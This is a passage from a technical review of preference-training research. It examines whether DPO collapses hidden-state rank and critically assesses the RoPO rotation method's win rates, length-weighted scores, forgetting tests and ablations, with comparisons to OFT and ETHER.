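Every SFT model was farther from the starting model than any two SFT models were from each other. DPO models were about as far from the starting model as from one another, and the distance hardly grew with more training steps. Chen and colleagues treat this as a failure to detect a clear effect of DPO, not as proof that there was none. The runs were short and used LoRA on a narrow function-calling task, so they don't show what prolonged DPO would do.

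Before GRPO, the top 1% of active features in their starting model received 42.7% of the total weight of the links, and GRPO left that concentration almost unchanged. Someone who measured only the model after GRPO might mistake the concentration for narrowing caused by reinforcement learning.

In *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) identified low-dimensional subspaces of the hidden states associated with repetition and with sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever a user believes. SFT moved these subspaces substantially. Reward-based training mostly left them in place and changed how often the model entered them or how strongly they affected its output. A subspace can rotate without losing dimensions, so these results are evidence about drift, not collapse. But they suggest that a model could begin to repeat itself more often without its hidden states losing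 rank.

### How the results can point in opposite directions

The disagreement about DPO may come partly from the use of different measures. Li and colleagues report effective rank, whereas Liu and colleagues make their claim about anisotropy, and both can rise together. For example, the hidden states (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 0.1) and (0, −0.1) have an effective rank of 1.06 and an average cosine similarity, which measures anisotropy, of −0.33. If training changes them to (11, 0), (9, 0), (10, 1) and (10, −1), effective rank rises to 2 because the states now vary equally in both directions, and the shared shift raises average cosine similarity to 0.99.

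Li, Javanmardi and colleagues found that standard DPO adds a shared shift to hidden states, which could raise their uncentred similarity without any loss of variety. Centring the states would remove this shift. Liu and colleagues do not say whether they centred the states before calculating the values in their table, but they probably did not. If $n$ centred states have equal lengths, their average pairwise cosine is $-1/(n-1)$, which is practically zero for thousands of tokens, so an anisotropy of 0.19 after centring would require very unequal lengths. Nobody has tested whether the shift explains the disagreement.

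Centring affects effective rank too. If four directions each have a variance of 1, the effective rank is 4. Adding a constant vector of length 4 along one of them lowers the uncentred value to 1.80 and leaves the centred value at 4. Zhao and colleagues do not centre the states in their formula for effective rank, so part of the low rank in the last layers may reflect a large average hidden state.

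The studies also sample different hidden states:

| | Li and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | SFT, DPO, RLVR | Several SFT sequences, one ending in DPO | SFT |
| Layers | Last, for post-training | All | All |
| Tokens | Last token of each text | Tokens from prompts and answers | Average over each text |
| Texts | Web pages | Prompts with fixed answers | Benchmark texts |

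Whether a study detects an effect can depend on which tokens it measures. *The Value Axis* (2026) trained models with DPO to prefer particular words and examined a direction in the hidden states that it interprets as tracking value. Across ten models, the share of cases in which this direction ranked the preferred word highest rose from 24.1% to 35.9% when measured in the model's answer, but only from 19.3% to 20.2% when measured in the user's prompt. A measurement on ordinary web text could similarly miss a loss of variety that occurs only when the model writes an answer.

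Findings from pretraining also differ on the direction of change. Li and colleagues measured effective rank on the last token of each text and found that it fell, rose and fell again. *NITP* (2026), which proposes a different pretraining objective, measures it on all tokens and reports a rapid and continuous fall under ordinary next-token training. The models and data also differed, so the choice of tokens may not fully explain the different results.

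The amount and kind of training could matter too. In Tülu, DPO follows one broad SFT stage, while in the sequence that Liu and colleagues describe, it follows general SFT and then SFT on long reasoning. Comparing the final model in that sequence with the original one would mix the effects of both SFT stages with those of DPO. Preference data about many kinds of answer may also require the model to learn more distinctions than data that mainly reward refusals.

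### What would count as collapse under DPO

A test for collapse should compare the DPO model with the SFT model it started from, using the same texts. It should centre the hidden states, cover several layers, and measure prompts and answers separately. Measuring only the weight matrices would not be enough, since Qi and colleagues found that the stable rank of these matrices hardly changed under DPO, and the hidden states may still have changed.

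A fall in effective rank would be evidence of collapse only if it exceeded the variation between repeat runs. Chen and colleagues show that a few runs can establish little. If training has no effect beyond ordinary variation, the starting model is statistically like one more run. The chance that it still lies farther from every one of $k$ runs than any two runs lie from each other can then be as high as $1/(k+1)$. Three runs therefore cannot give a significance level below 25%, however large the change. Comparing DPO with an equally long SFT control is more informative. With four runs of each, chance alone would completely separate the two sets of results at most one time in 35.

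A fall in rank would count as collapse only if the hidden states also became less useful, which linear probes or fixed-budget training on new tasks could detect.

To connect collapse with over-optimisation, researchers would need to continue DPO past the point where the win rate peaks, at several values of $\beta$. If collapse is the cause, models with a lower effective rank should do worse than others at the same KL divergence from the reference model. If the win rate falls while rank stays level or rises, loss of rank cannot explain the decline. The Tülu measurements do not settle this, because the models were trained with a recipe tuned to produce a good model.

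## Rotation-constrained preference optimisation compared with other methods

RoPO's designers expect its rotation constraint to prevent over-optimisation by stopping neurons from crowding together. The method could work even if that explanation is wrong, so its results are worth examining separately. Yang and colleagues compare it with thirteen other preference-training methods. *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an unrelated method with almost the same name, for handling noise in preference data.

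### How the method works

RoPO starts from the SFT model and changes only the query and value matrices in the attention layers. It splits each neuron $w_i$ into its length $m_i$ and its direction $\hat w_i$. It freezes the directions, rotates all of them by one shared orthogonal matrix $R$, and trains $R$ and the lengths. For an input $x$, the output of neuron $i$ is

$$z_i = m_i\,(R\,\hat w_i)^\top x.$$

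At the start, $R$ is the identity and each $m_i$ is the neuron's original length, so the model behaves exactly like the SFT model. Gradient descent on the DPO loss then adjusts the lengths and the parameters of $R$. After training, developers compute $m_i R\,\hat w_i$ once and store it as the new neuron, so the finished model has the same size and speed as the original.

The rotation has three factors:

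$$R = G_1 G_2 H, \qquad H = (I - 2u_1u_1^\top)(I - 2u_2u_2^\top).$$

The matrix $H$ is a product of two Householder reflections with trainable unit vectors $u_1$ and $u_2$. Both vectors start as (1, 0, …, 0), so the reflections cancel and $H$ starts as the identity. The main text of the paper writes the second reflection as $I - u_2u_2^\top$, omitting the factor of 2 that the appendix includes. Without that factor, the matrix would remove the component along $u_2$, and training would start from a model with the first coordinate of every query and value neuron set to zero.

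$G_1$ and $G_2$ are layers of Givens rotations, each of which rotates vectors in the plane of two neighbouring coordinates. $G_1$ pairs coordinates 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on, while $G_2$ pairs 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and so on. All the rotation angles start at zero.

For a matrix with $d$ rows and $n$ columns, RoPO trains $3d - 1 + n$ numbers. If both are 4,096, the total is 16,383:

| Part | Trainable numbers |
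|---|---|
| Neuron lengths | 4,096 |
| Givens angles | 4,095 |
| Two reflection vectors | 8,192 |
| Total | 16,383 |

LoRA with rank 4 trains 32,768 numbers for the same matrix. In Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, the value matrix has only 1,024 columns, which reduces the counts for that matrix to 13,311 for RoPO and 20,480 for LoRA. Yang and colleagues say RoPO trains about 0.015% of the model's parameters. Applying the rotation's factors to one vector of 4,096 numbers takes about 33,000 multiplications, compared with 16.8 million for a full rotation matrix.

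The 2024 version of RoPO uses four Givens layers, $G_1 G_2 G_1' G_2'$, and no reflections. It trains $2(d-1) + n$ parameters, or 12,286 for a square matrix of width 4,096. The primed layers rotate clockwise and the others anticlockwise, but this does not enlarge the set of possible rotations, because every angle can be positive or negative.

*Orthogonal Finetuning for Direct Preference Optimization* also writes the rotated layer as $(RW)x$, without the transpose. Taken literally, that formula rotates the layer's outputs and changes the angles between the weight vectors whose dot products with the input give those outputs. The 2025 paper includes the transpose, so the earlier formula may just be a notation error. Other researchers could check this against the group's published code for the 2024 version.

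### Which rotations RoPO can make

Yang and colleagues claim that $G_1G_2$ can turn any vector into any other of the same length. The first basis vector, (1, 0, 0, …, 0), is a counterexample. $G_2$ acts first and leaves this vector unchanged, because it does not act on coordinate 1. $G_1$ then rotates the vector within the plane of coordinates 1 and 2, so no choice of angles can turn it into (0, 0, 1, 0, …, 0).

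Other basis vectors don't spread much further. $G_2$ can spread one coordinate over two, and $G_1$ can spread those two over four, so in a layer of width 4,096 the Givens part mixes each coordinate with at most three others. The four layers of the 2024 version can spread a coordinate over at most eight coordinates.

The published proof uses a long chain of rotations, each acting on the result of the one before. The rotations set a vector's coordinates to zero one at a time, each moving the remaining length into the next coordinate, until the vector lies along the last axis. A similar process, run backwards, then takes the vector to the target. $G_1$ and $G_2$ apply most of their rotations in parallel, so they contain no such chain, and they have no angles left for the reversed process.

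The two reflections let the complete matrix $R$ turn any one neuron to any direction, which the Givens layers alone cannot do. Together, the reflections rotate the plane containing $u_1$ and $u_2$ by twice the angle between them. They can therefore carry a vector $v$ to any other vector $y$ of the same length when $u_1$ and $u_2$ lie in the plane of $v$ and $y$, separated by half the angle between $v$ and $y$.

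RoPO applies the same rotation, $R$, to all the neurons. $H$ rotates one plane and leaves the other 4,094 dimensions unchanged, while the Givens layers make local adjustments. After accounting for the fixed length of the two unit vectors, $R$ has at most 12,285 degrees of freedom, compared with 8,386,560 for an arbitrary rotation. RoPO can therefore reach only a small subset of the matrices that preserve the angles between neurons.

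The starting point narrows the choice further. Write $e$ for the first coordinate axis and $a$ for the difference between the first small changes to $u_1$ and $u_2$. To first order,

$$H - I = 2(a e^\top - e a^\top).$$

At first, the reflections can only tilt the first coordinate axis towards another direction. This axis is no better a starting point than any other, because the numbering of coordinates in a trained network is arbitrary. The vectors can move away from this axis later in training.

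### Set-up of the comparisons

Yang and colleagues trained three base models, Mistral-7B, Llama-2-13B and Llama-3-8B. For the main tests, they first applied SFT on UltraChat, a collection of 200,000 conversations, and then preference training on UltraFeedback, whose comparisons come from AI judgements. GPT-4o compared each model's answers with GPT-4's on prompts from AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard (500 questions) and MT-Bench (80 questions), judging each pair in both orders.

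Several of the competing methods also try to prevent over-optimisation or excessive length:

| Method | Change to DPO |
|---|---|
| IPO | Aims for a fixed margin |
| SimPO | Drops the reference model and averages log-probabilities per token |
| WPO | Reweights pairs to imitate data from the current model |
| SamPO | Samples tokens so that longer answers do not have more influence |
| LD-DPO | Gives less weight to the part of an answer that exceeds the shorter one's length |
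| DPO with LoRA | Keeps the loss but trains only low-rank corrections |

The learning rate was 0.001 for RoPO, 0.00002 for LoRA and 0.000001 for methods that train every weight. These values are not directly comparable, because a step of 0.001 in an angle has a different effect from the same step in a weight. Yang and colleagues describe an extensive search for good settings but do not list the learning rates they tried for LoRA.

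The learning rate also roughly limits how far RoPO could rotate the weights. Adam, the optimiser in these experiments, usually moves a parameter by no more than about the learning rate at each step. UltraFeedback in its common paired form has about 61,000 comparisons, or about 480 batches of 128. With warm-up and decay, a Givens angle could turn by at most about 14 degrees in one epoch. This limit is much larger than the 0.4 degrees estimated earlier for a typical neuron in Mistral's public DPO stage. The RoPO papers do not report how far the weights actually moved.

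### Win rates

The main results include a length-controlled (LC) win rate for AlpacaEval 2. This measure uses a statistical model of the judge's choices to estimate how often a method would win if its answers were as long as its opponent's. The other scores use the group's own length weighting, which multiplies the win rate by the ratio of GPT-4's answer length to the tested model's.

| Method | Mistral, LC | Mistral, answer length | Mistral, MT-Bench weighted | Llama-2, LC | Llama-2, MT-Bench weighted |
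|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 2.5 | 790 | 12.8 | 2.3 | 8.7 |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 9.7 | 1,347 | 14.8 | 8.0 | 15.0 |
| DPO, β = 0.3 | 8.1 | 1,194 | 13.8 | 4.7 | 11.5 |
| IPO | 5.0 | 1,007 | 11.1 | 4.3 | 10.1 |
| SimPO | 10.6 | 1,562 | 17.3 | 8.4 | 12.5 |
| WPO | 10.7 | 1,506 | 20.3 | 8.0 | 17.8 |
| SamPO | 11.2 | 1,156 | 22.1 | 7.4 | 14.2 |
| LD-DPO | 10.8 | 979 | 20.6 | 7.3 | 18.4 |
| DPO with LoRA | 6.2 | 962 | 16.0 | 5.1 | 6.2 |
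| RoPO | 11.4 | 1,042 | 24.0 | 8.9 | 22.4 |

RoPO has the highest score in every win-rate column, but on AlpacaEval 2 it leads the best competitor by only 0.2 points on Mistral, fewer than two of the 805 questions, and 0.5 points on Llama-2. If each question counts as a simple win or loss, a win rate of 11% on 805 questions has a standard error of about 1.1 points. Testing all methods on the same questions reduces the noise in the differences, but the tables include no repeat training runs from which to estimate the remaining noise.

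RoPO's lead over DPO is larger (1.7 points on Mistral and 0.9 on Llama-2), and its answers are shorter than DPO's on both models. RoPO also does much better than DPO with LoRA, which gives even shorter answers than RoPO on both models. Having few trainable parameters therefore doesn't explain RoPO's win rate, although the learning rate in the LoRA runs may have been too low for the models to learn much.

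Yang and colleagues claim larger advantages over the best baseline in the conference proceedings abstract than in the paper itself. The proceedings abstract gives up to 3.27 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 6.2 to 7.5 on MT-Bench. The abstract in the paper gives 0.5 and 1.9 to 4.0, which match the paper's tables. The larger figures may come from an earlier draft that compared RoPO with fewer methods. Without WPO, SamPO and LD-DPO, RoPO's leads on MT-Bench would be 6.7 and 7.4 points, close to the proceedings figures.

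It is also unclear which model was the judge. *Orthogonal Finetuning for Direct Preference Optimization* names GPT-4 Turbo, while the 2025 paper names GPT-4o. Yet every baseline that appears in both papers has the same length-weighted scores on Mistral, apart from rounding. Two different judges are unlikely to give such similar scores, so one paper may name the wrong judge. Or the later paper may have compared RoPO scores from a new judge with baseline scores from the old one, in which case part of RoPO's lead could be due to the change of judge.

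### A score that rewards short answers

The length-weighted score is

$$\text{weighted win rate} = \text{win rate} \times \frac{\text{length of GPT-4's answers}}{\text{length of the model's answers}}.$$

Yang and colleagues introduced it because GPT-4 tends to prefer longer answers. They don't state the unit of length, but the values fit the character counts AlpacaEval usually reports. The unit doesn't affect the ratio.

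The correction can be very large. Mistral's answers on AlpacaEval 2 had an average length of 1,042 with RoPO and 1,347 with DPO, so RoPO would score 29% higher if both models won equally often. Halving an answer's length also has the same effect on the score as doubling the win rate. A model whose answers are as long as GPT-4's and win 10% of the time scores 10. If its answers become a quarter as long and win only 4% of the time, its score rises to 16. The score can also exceed 100%. Because it combines answer quality with length, and long answers are one of the symptoms that RoPO is supposed to relieve, the score cannot show that answers improved apart from becoming shorter.

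The paper does not list unweighted win rates, but multiplying each score by the average answer length recovers them up to a common factor, if the weighting was based on averages over the whole test. The table below gives them as percentages of RoPO's unweighted win rate.

| Method | Mistral, AlpacaEval 2 | Mistral, Arena-Hard | Mistral, MT-Bench | Llama-2, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama-2, Arena-Hard | Llama-2, MT-Bench |
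|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 98 | 103 | 101 | 92 | 83 | 69 |
| SimPO | 111 | 107 | 120 | 104 | 105 | 50 |
| WPO | 123 | 115 | 146 | 104 | 105 | 81 |
| SamPO | 107 | 104 | 122 | 89 | 92 | 65 |
| LD-DPO | 92 | 87 | 96 | 86 | 82 | 81 |

On Mistral, this calculation puts WPO, SimPO and SamPO ahead of RoPO on all three tests, and DPO about level with it. RoPO does better on Llama-2, especially on MT-Bench, where it leads with or without the weighting. Unweighted rates have the opposite fault, because they don't correct for the judge's preference for long answers. On the length-controlled rates, which lie between the two extremes, RoPO and its best competitors are close.

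MT-Bench also has too few questions to distinguish methods with similar scores. Each of its 80 questions accounts for 1.25 points of unweighted win rate, and a rate of 24% has a standard error of nearly 5 points. RoPO's weighted leads of 1.9 points on Mistral and 4.0 on Llama-2 could easily come from a few questions.

### Keeping what the model learned before

To test for forgetting, Yang and colleagues first trained Llama-3-8B on eight sets of commonsense questions. They then trained it on conversations with SFT, applied preference training, and tested it on the questions again.

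| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | Average on eight question sets | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on the questions | 3.4 | 85.0 | 74.2 |
| RoPO | 13.7 | 85.4 | 74.7 |
| IPO | 7.6 | 85.1 | 74.9 |
| DPO with LoRA | 9.4 | 85.0 | 74.4 |
| WPO | 13.5 | 84.3 | 74.0 |
| SamPO | 13.0 | 84.2 | 73.0 |
| DPO | 11.6 | 83.8 | 73.0 |
| KTO | 8.0 | 76.2 | 44.5 |
| SimPO | 12.7 | 70.5 | 33.6 |

RoPO has the highest AlpacaEval score and the highest average accuracy, though WPO is within 0.2 points on AlpacaEval and 1.1 points on accuracy. IPO and LoRA retain accuracy about as well as RoPO but win fewer comparisons. Plain DPO loses only 1.2 points of accuracy, so there is little forgetting for RoPO to prevent in this experiment.

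The large losses under SimPO and KTO seem to come at least partly from forgetting the expected answer format, rather than from forgetting facts. BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions, so random guessing would get about half right, and SimPO's 33.6% is far below that. Yang and colleagues read some of the answers and found models writing out the content of an option instead of choosing it, or replying that they did not know. Comparing the probabilities of the permitted answers could show whether the models still had the knowledge.

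The table also lacks the most useful baseline, the model after SFT on conversations and just before preference training. Without it, readers can't tell how much each stage reduced accuracy. The 2024 paper includes a row labelled SFT with an average of 57.9%. If preference training had started from that model, DPO would have raised accuracy by 26 points, which seems unlikely. The row may be for a model that was never trained on the question sets.

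Two other rows have uncertain labels. The 2024 paper's ORPO results reappear in the 2025 paper as DPOP, identical on all eight sets after rounding. The LoRA results match runs that the 2024 paper describes as rank 16, but the 2025 paper describes its LoRA baseline as rank 4. These problems don't change RoPO's score, but they make the comparison less reliable.

A second experiment trained Llama-3-8B on mathematics, first with SFT and then with preference pairs. GSM8K tests the mathematics the model was learning, while ARC (school science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) test abilities it already had.

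| Method | GSM8K | ARC | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 75.1 | 58.9 | 81.3 |
| DPO | 77.3 | 57.2 | 81.0 |
| SimPO | 77.5 | 56.2 | 80.4 |
| IPO | 76.0 | 58.7 | 81.1 |
| DPO with LoRA | 76.8 | 58.2 | 81.1 |
| RoPO | 77.3 | 58.7 | 81.3 |

RoPO learned as much mathematics as DPO and scored 1.5 points higher on ARC. An effective guard against forgetting should produce this pattern, and length weighting does not contribute to it. But the margins are small, and LoRA is within half a point of RoPO on every test. IPO equals RoPO on ARC, although Yang and colleagues say that RoPO outperformed all baselines on the two older tasks.

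Yang and colleagues also compare individual answers. One question asked for the probability that two dice total at least 3, which is 35/36. The DPO model gave 91/36, which is greater than 1. The RoPO model gave 8/9, also wrong, but they point out that it used the right method, subtracting the unwanted cases from 1. A few selected answers cannot establish how often such a difference occurs.

### Repetition and human judgement

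To measure diversity, Yang and colleagues calculated the share of distinct sequences among all sequences of one, two, three and four words, then took the geometric mean of the four shares. They report that every competing method except IPO reduced diversity markedly, and that RoPO achieved the best combination of diversity and weighted win rate.

Length affects this measure too. As a text grows, common words and phrases recur, so the share of distinct ones falls even without pointless repetition. Part of RoPO's advantage over DPO may therefore come from its shorter answers. In the 2024 version, however, RoPO's answers were more diverse than the SFT model's despite being longer, so length does not explain that result. Neither comparison shows whether a model gives varied answers when given the same prompt repeatedly.

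The human evaluation does not rely on the weighting formula or the preferences of a GPT-4 judge. Five annotators compared answers from Llama-3 models to questions from AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench. Their instructions mentioned helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and detail, so they had no explicit reason to favour short answers. Yang and colleagues present the result as evidence that RoPO satisfies instructions with shorter answers. They report statistical significance at the 5% level and agreement between annotators of 0.5 to 0.7 on the kappa scale, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

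### Drift at similar win rates

Gao and colleagues' results are a reason to compare methods at equal distance from the reference model. Yang and colleagues tracked Llama-3-8B over one epoch and found that RoPO drifted much as DPO with $\beta = 0.3$ did. With both, the probabilities of chosen and rejected answers fell less than under ordinary DPO. RoPO still ranked the chosen answer above the rejected one about as often as DPO with $\beta = 0.1$ did.

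The two drift curves were similar, but the win rates differed. In the 2024 experiments on Llama-3, RoPO's weighted score on AlpacaEval 2 was 11.4, compared with 8.0 for DPO with $\beta = 0.3$. On MT-Bench, the weighted scores were 26.2 and 17.2. RoPO's answers were 6 to 7% longer on these tests, so the weighting slightly reduced its lead. These results are the best evidence in either paper that RoPO does more than early stopping would.

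The evidence is still indirect. The scores come from the 2024 version of the method and the drift curves from the 2025 version. Yang and colleagues call the plotted quantity KL divergence, but they show it separately for chosen and rejected answers, so it is probably an average log-ratio over fixed answers rather than a true KL divergence. Two models can agree closely on those fixed answers and still differ on the answers they generate themselves.

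A direct test would be to train models with both methods at several values of $\beta$, save checkpoints throughout, and plot length-controlled win rate against KL divergence on freshly sampled answers. RoPO would pass if it had a higher win rate than DPO at equal divergence. Even then, the rotation might not be the cause, because the DPO runs trained every weight in the model, while RoPO changed only the query and value matrices.

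## Ablations: is it the rotation that helps?

RoPO differs from ordinary DPO in several ways at once. It fixes the angles between neurons, trains a tiny share of the parameters, changes only the query and value matrices, uses a different learning rate, and lets the outputs drift less. Any of these could explain its shorter answers or higher win rates. An ablation removes or replaces one part of a method to see what that part contributes. The main explanations predict different results:

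| Possible cause | What an experiment should find |
|---|---|
| Fixed angles between neurons | The benefit disappears if an equally small set of parameters can change the angles |
| Few trainable parameters | Other compact methods, such as LoRA, give the same benefit |
| Small steps | Training every weight more slowly, or for less time, gives the same benefit |
| Small output drift | All methods do equally well at the same KL divergence |

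These explanations overlap, since few parameters or small steps might help only because the outputs then drift less.

### Rotating on the other side

*Orthogonal Finetuning for Direct Preference Optimization* contains the most direct test of whether the rotation helps. One variant applies the rotation on the other side of the weight matrix, which preserves the singular values but lets the angles between neurons change. Other variants keep the angles fixed and remove something else. The paper also tests DPO with LoRA and with DoRA. DoRA splits each neuron into a length and a direction, as RoPO does, but changes the direction with a low-rank correction.

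The averages below cover the length-weighted scores on three tests for both Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. The last two columns are for Mistral on MT-Bench.

| Version | Angles | Average of six scores | MT-Bench score | Answer length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full RoPO (2024) | fixed | 17.9 | 22.84 | 968 |
| All rotations defined in one direction | fixed | 16.0 | 21.96 | 1,007 |
| Rotation on the other side | free | 15.4 | 18.10 | 1,059 |
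| No trainable lengths | fixed | 12.5 | 13.28 | 1,001 |
| No reverse rotations | fixed | 11.1 | 11.99 | 863 |
| DPO with DoRA, rank 4 | free | 14.6 | 17.03 | 953 |
| DPO with LoRA, rank 16 | free | 13.2 | 17.71 | 996 |
| DPO, all weights | free | 14.4 | 14.78 | 1,591 |

Moving the rotation to the other side lowered scores by 2.5 points on average, which the paper takes as evidence that keeping the energy constant is effective. This variant beat DPO by 1.0 point, compared with 3.5 points for RoPO. Weighting both versions by RoPO's answer lengths reduces the gap between the two versions to about 1.8 points.

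It kept much more of RoPO's reduction in answer length relative to DPO, at 83 to 85% across the three tests on Mistral. LoRA and DoRA also gave short answers, so preventing long answers on Mistral evidently does not require fixed angles. The Llama-3 results are less informative because DPO's answers were only 4 to 8% longer than RoPO's. The ablations cover only win rates and length, so they cannot show whether fixed angles reduce forgetting.

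### How much of the difference is noise?

Neither RoPO paper reports repeat training runs, but one ablation is nearly a repeat. The one-directional variant has as many angles as the full 2024 method but defines them all in the same direction, instead of half clockwise and half anticlockwise. Because angles can be negative, both versions can produce exactly the same matrices.

They should also train in the same way. If every angle starts at zero, reversing the definition of an angle reverses the sign of its gradient. Adam, the optimiser, then takes a step of the same size in the opposite direction, and the rotation matrix changes exactly as before. The two versions should differ only through chance effects, such as data order, rounding or the random sampling of answers. Yet their averages differ by 1.9 points, almost as much as the 2.5 points attributed to fixed angles.

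The one-directional variant scored lower on all six tests, but this could still be due to chance. The six scores come from only two trained models, so one unlucky run would lower three scores together. The variant may also have differed in some way that the paper does not describe.

The choice of test questions also adds uncertainty. Treating the scores as ordinary win rates gives each six-score average a standard error of about 1.2 points. Using the same questions for every version reduces the error in the differences between versions but doesn't remove the variation between training runs.

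### Which version kept the angles?

The 2024 paper's formulas for RoPO, $(RW)x$, and for the variant, $(WR')x$, both omit the transpose. Taken literally, they swap the roles of the two versions, so the ablation would favour the one that changes the angles.

The reported parameter count suggests this is only a notation error. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers, and its value matrices have 4,096 inputs but only 1,024 outputs. Rotating the input side takes 688,000 trainable parameters, including the lengths, which is 0.0086% of the model's 8.03 billion and matches the share the paper reports. Rotating the output side would take 0.0061%.

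However, these counts also contradict the paper's statement that the two versions have equally many parameters, which would be true for square matrices. If both versions used the same four rotation layers on these models, the variant had 29% fewer trainable parameters. It also mixed the outputs of neighbouring neurons, whereas RoPO mixed neighbouring coordinates of the input. The variant may therefore have scored lower because it changed the angles, because it had fewer parameters, or because the changes it could make were less useful.

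### Fixed angles are not sufficient

Removing the trainable neuron lengths reduced the average by 5.4 points, twice as much as moving the rotation. On MT-Bench, Mistral's score fell from 22.84 to 13.28, close to the SFT model's 12.81. This variant is the purest test of a rotation constraint because it changes only the rotation. It averaged 12.5, below DPO's 14.4 and about level with rank-4 LoRA's 12.4. Much of RoPO's advantage therefore depends on rescaling the neurons.

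Removing the reverse rotations reduced the average by 6.8 points. The paper attributes this to excessive regularisation, meaning the constraint left the model too little freedom to learn to follow instructions. Mistral's short MT-Bench answers support this explanation, averaging 863 in length, compared with 808 for the SFT model and 968 for full RoPO. But the reverse rotations have no special role beyond adding freedom. Removing them halves the number of angles, and the rotation can then spread any one coordinate over only four coordinates instead of eight.

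Yang and colleagues repeated this kind of test with the 2025 version, which combines Givens rotations with two Householder reflections. The first two columns show length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, and the others show length-weighted scores on MT-Bench.

| Version | Mistral, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama-3, AlpacaEval 2 | Mistral, MT-Bench | Llama-3, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full RoPO (2025) | 11.4 | 13.7 | 23.6 | 28.3 |
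| Without the reflections | 9.5 | 10.6 | 19.6 | 16.8 |
| Without the Givens rotations | 10.2 | 11.4 | 21.8 | 22.6 |
| DPO with DoRA, rank 4 | 10.0 | 11.2 | 17.0 | 20.7 |

All three RoPO versions preserve the angles exactly, but removing the reflections lowered the six length-weighted scores by 4.6 points on average. Removing the Givens rotations lowered them by 2.5, the same drop as from moving the rotation to the other side in 2024. Without the reflections, RoPO also scored below DoRA on AlpacaEval 2 for both models, even though DoRA can change the angles. How much a method can learn within its constraint affects these scores at least as much as whether it preserves the angles.

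The ablations also reproduce poorly. Without its reflections, the 2025 version has the same two Givens layers and trainable lengths as the 2024 version without its reverse rotations. Yet one paper reports an MT-Bench score of 19.6 for Mistral and an average of 14.0 across all six scores, while the other reports 11.99 and 11.1. A change of judge or training settings could explain the difference, although the DoRA scores are the same in both papers apart from rounding.

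### Unequal learning rates

Yang and colleagues present DoRA as RoPO without the rotation, but it is not a clean control because the learning rates also differed, at 0.00002 for DoRA and 0.001 for RoPO. Both methods train neuron lengths directly, so the rates can be compared directly for these parameters. One epoch could change a neuron's length by at most about 0.24 in RoPO and 0.005 in DoRA, by the same estimate that put the limit on a Givens angle at about 14 degrees. RoPO lost 5.4 points when its neuron lengths were fixed, so DoRA's lower scores may come partly from lengths that hardly changed.

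LoRA used the same low learning rate as DoRA. A fair comparison would tune the learning rate separately for each method over a wide range. The papers also include no test of whether DPO on all weights, with a lower learning rate or an earlier stop, would have produced answers as short as RoPO's without losing its win rate.

### The original case for preserving angles

The idea that knowledge lies in the angles between neurons comes from the OFT paper. Qiu and colleagues supported it with an experiment on an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. Each neuron $w$ in its convolutional layers responds to a patch $x$ of its input with the inner product

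$$w^\top x = \|w\|\,\|x\|\cos\phi,$$

where $\phi$ is the angle between the neuron and the patch. They trained the network on pictures of flowers in the ordinary way. At test time, they replaced the inner product with either $\cos\phi$ alone or the product of lengths $\|w\|\,\|x\|$ alone. The network reconstructed the pictures almost perfectly from the cosines, but the lengths gave nothing useful.

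This shows that the directions of neurons matter, but it concerns only the angle between a neuron and its input. Rotating the weights changes that angle while preserving the angles between neurons. The experiment therefore gives a reason to expect rotations to change a model's behaviour, but not to preserve its knowledge.

The comparison with lengths was also uneven. Without the cosine, every neuron in a layer produces the same pattern of patch lengths, multiplied by its own constant, so the network loses almost all the differences between neurons regardless of what information the lengths contained.

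Qiu and colleagues also tested the constraint by removing it. They trained Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text, to follow an additional control image. After 20 epochs, OFT followed the control image accurately, but the same method without the orthogonality requirement produced no realistic image. They show this result in sample images and report no scores for it.

OFT beat LoRA in the OFT paper's larger comparisons. For images that had to follow a map of objects and regions, the overlap with the requested map was 27.1% for OFT and 23.0% for LoRA. When trained to depict a particular subject, OFT was still stable after 2,000 steps, by which time ordinary fine-tuning had begun to produce collapsed images. The collapse resembles over-optimisation, and RoPO's designers hoped for this kind of stability over long training. But OFT multiplies the weights by a matrix, whereas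 LoRA adds one to them, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of orthogonality.

### OFT without orthogonality

A later experiment contradicts the finding that OFT fails without orthogonality. *ETHER* (Bini, Roth and colleagues, 2024) compares OFT with a version called Naive, which replaces the orthogonal matrix with an unconstrained one. Both versions start from the identity matrix, use four blocks per matrix and have the same number of trainable entries. However, OFT has about half as many effective degrees of freedom, because the Cayley transform uses only the difference between each entry and its mirror image across the diagonal.

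They used Stable Diffusion for two tasks that Qiu and colleagues also used: depicting particular subjects and following a map of regions. In the table, "subject match" is the similarity between image encodings of the generated and real subjects, "prompt match" compares the image with the text, and "diversity" measures how much generated images differ. "Map overlap" compares the requested map with one recovered from the generated image. "Image distance" compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better.

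| Method | Subject match | Prompt match | Diversity | Map overlap, % | Image distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OFT | 0.652 | 0.241 | 0.725 | 24.5 | 31.1 |
| Naive | 0.648 | 0.245 | 0.730 | 24.3 | 29.9 |
| ETHER | 0.567 | 0.256 | 0.766 | 24.6 | 32.0 |
| ETHER+ | 0.666 | 0.240 | 0.729 | 27.3 | 31.0 |

OFT and Naive performed about equally. Bini and colleagues also measured hyperspherical energy, which changed under Naive but not under OFT. Preserving the energy therefore made no clear difference to performance in this setting.

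The learning rate may explain why the two groups disagree. Bini and colleagues found that both versions worked best at the same rate, 0.0001, but differed at higher rates. If Qiu and colleagues used a rate that suited OFT but was too high for the unconstrained matrix, removing the constraint could have ruined the images. Orthogonality would then make training more tolerant of a poor learning rate without improving the best result. But orthogonality doesn't prevent collapse altogether. At ten times the best rate, OFT also stopped following the prompts, and large random rotations left Stable Diffusion unable to generate images.

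The table's other two methods provide more evidence. ETHER multiplies the weights by a reflection $I - 2uu^\top$ in each block, where $u$ is a trainable unit vector, and so preserves the angles. ETHER+ instead uses

$$H^+ = I - uu^\top + vv^\top$$

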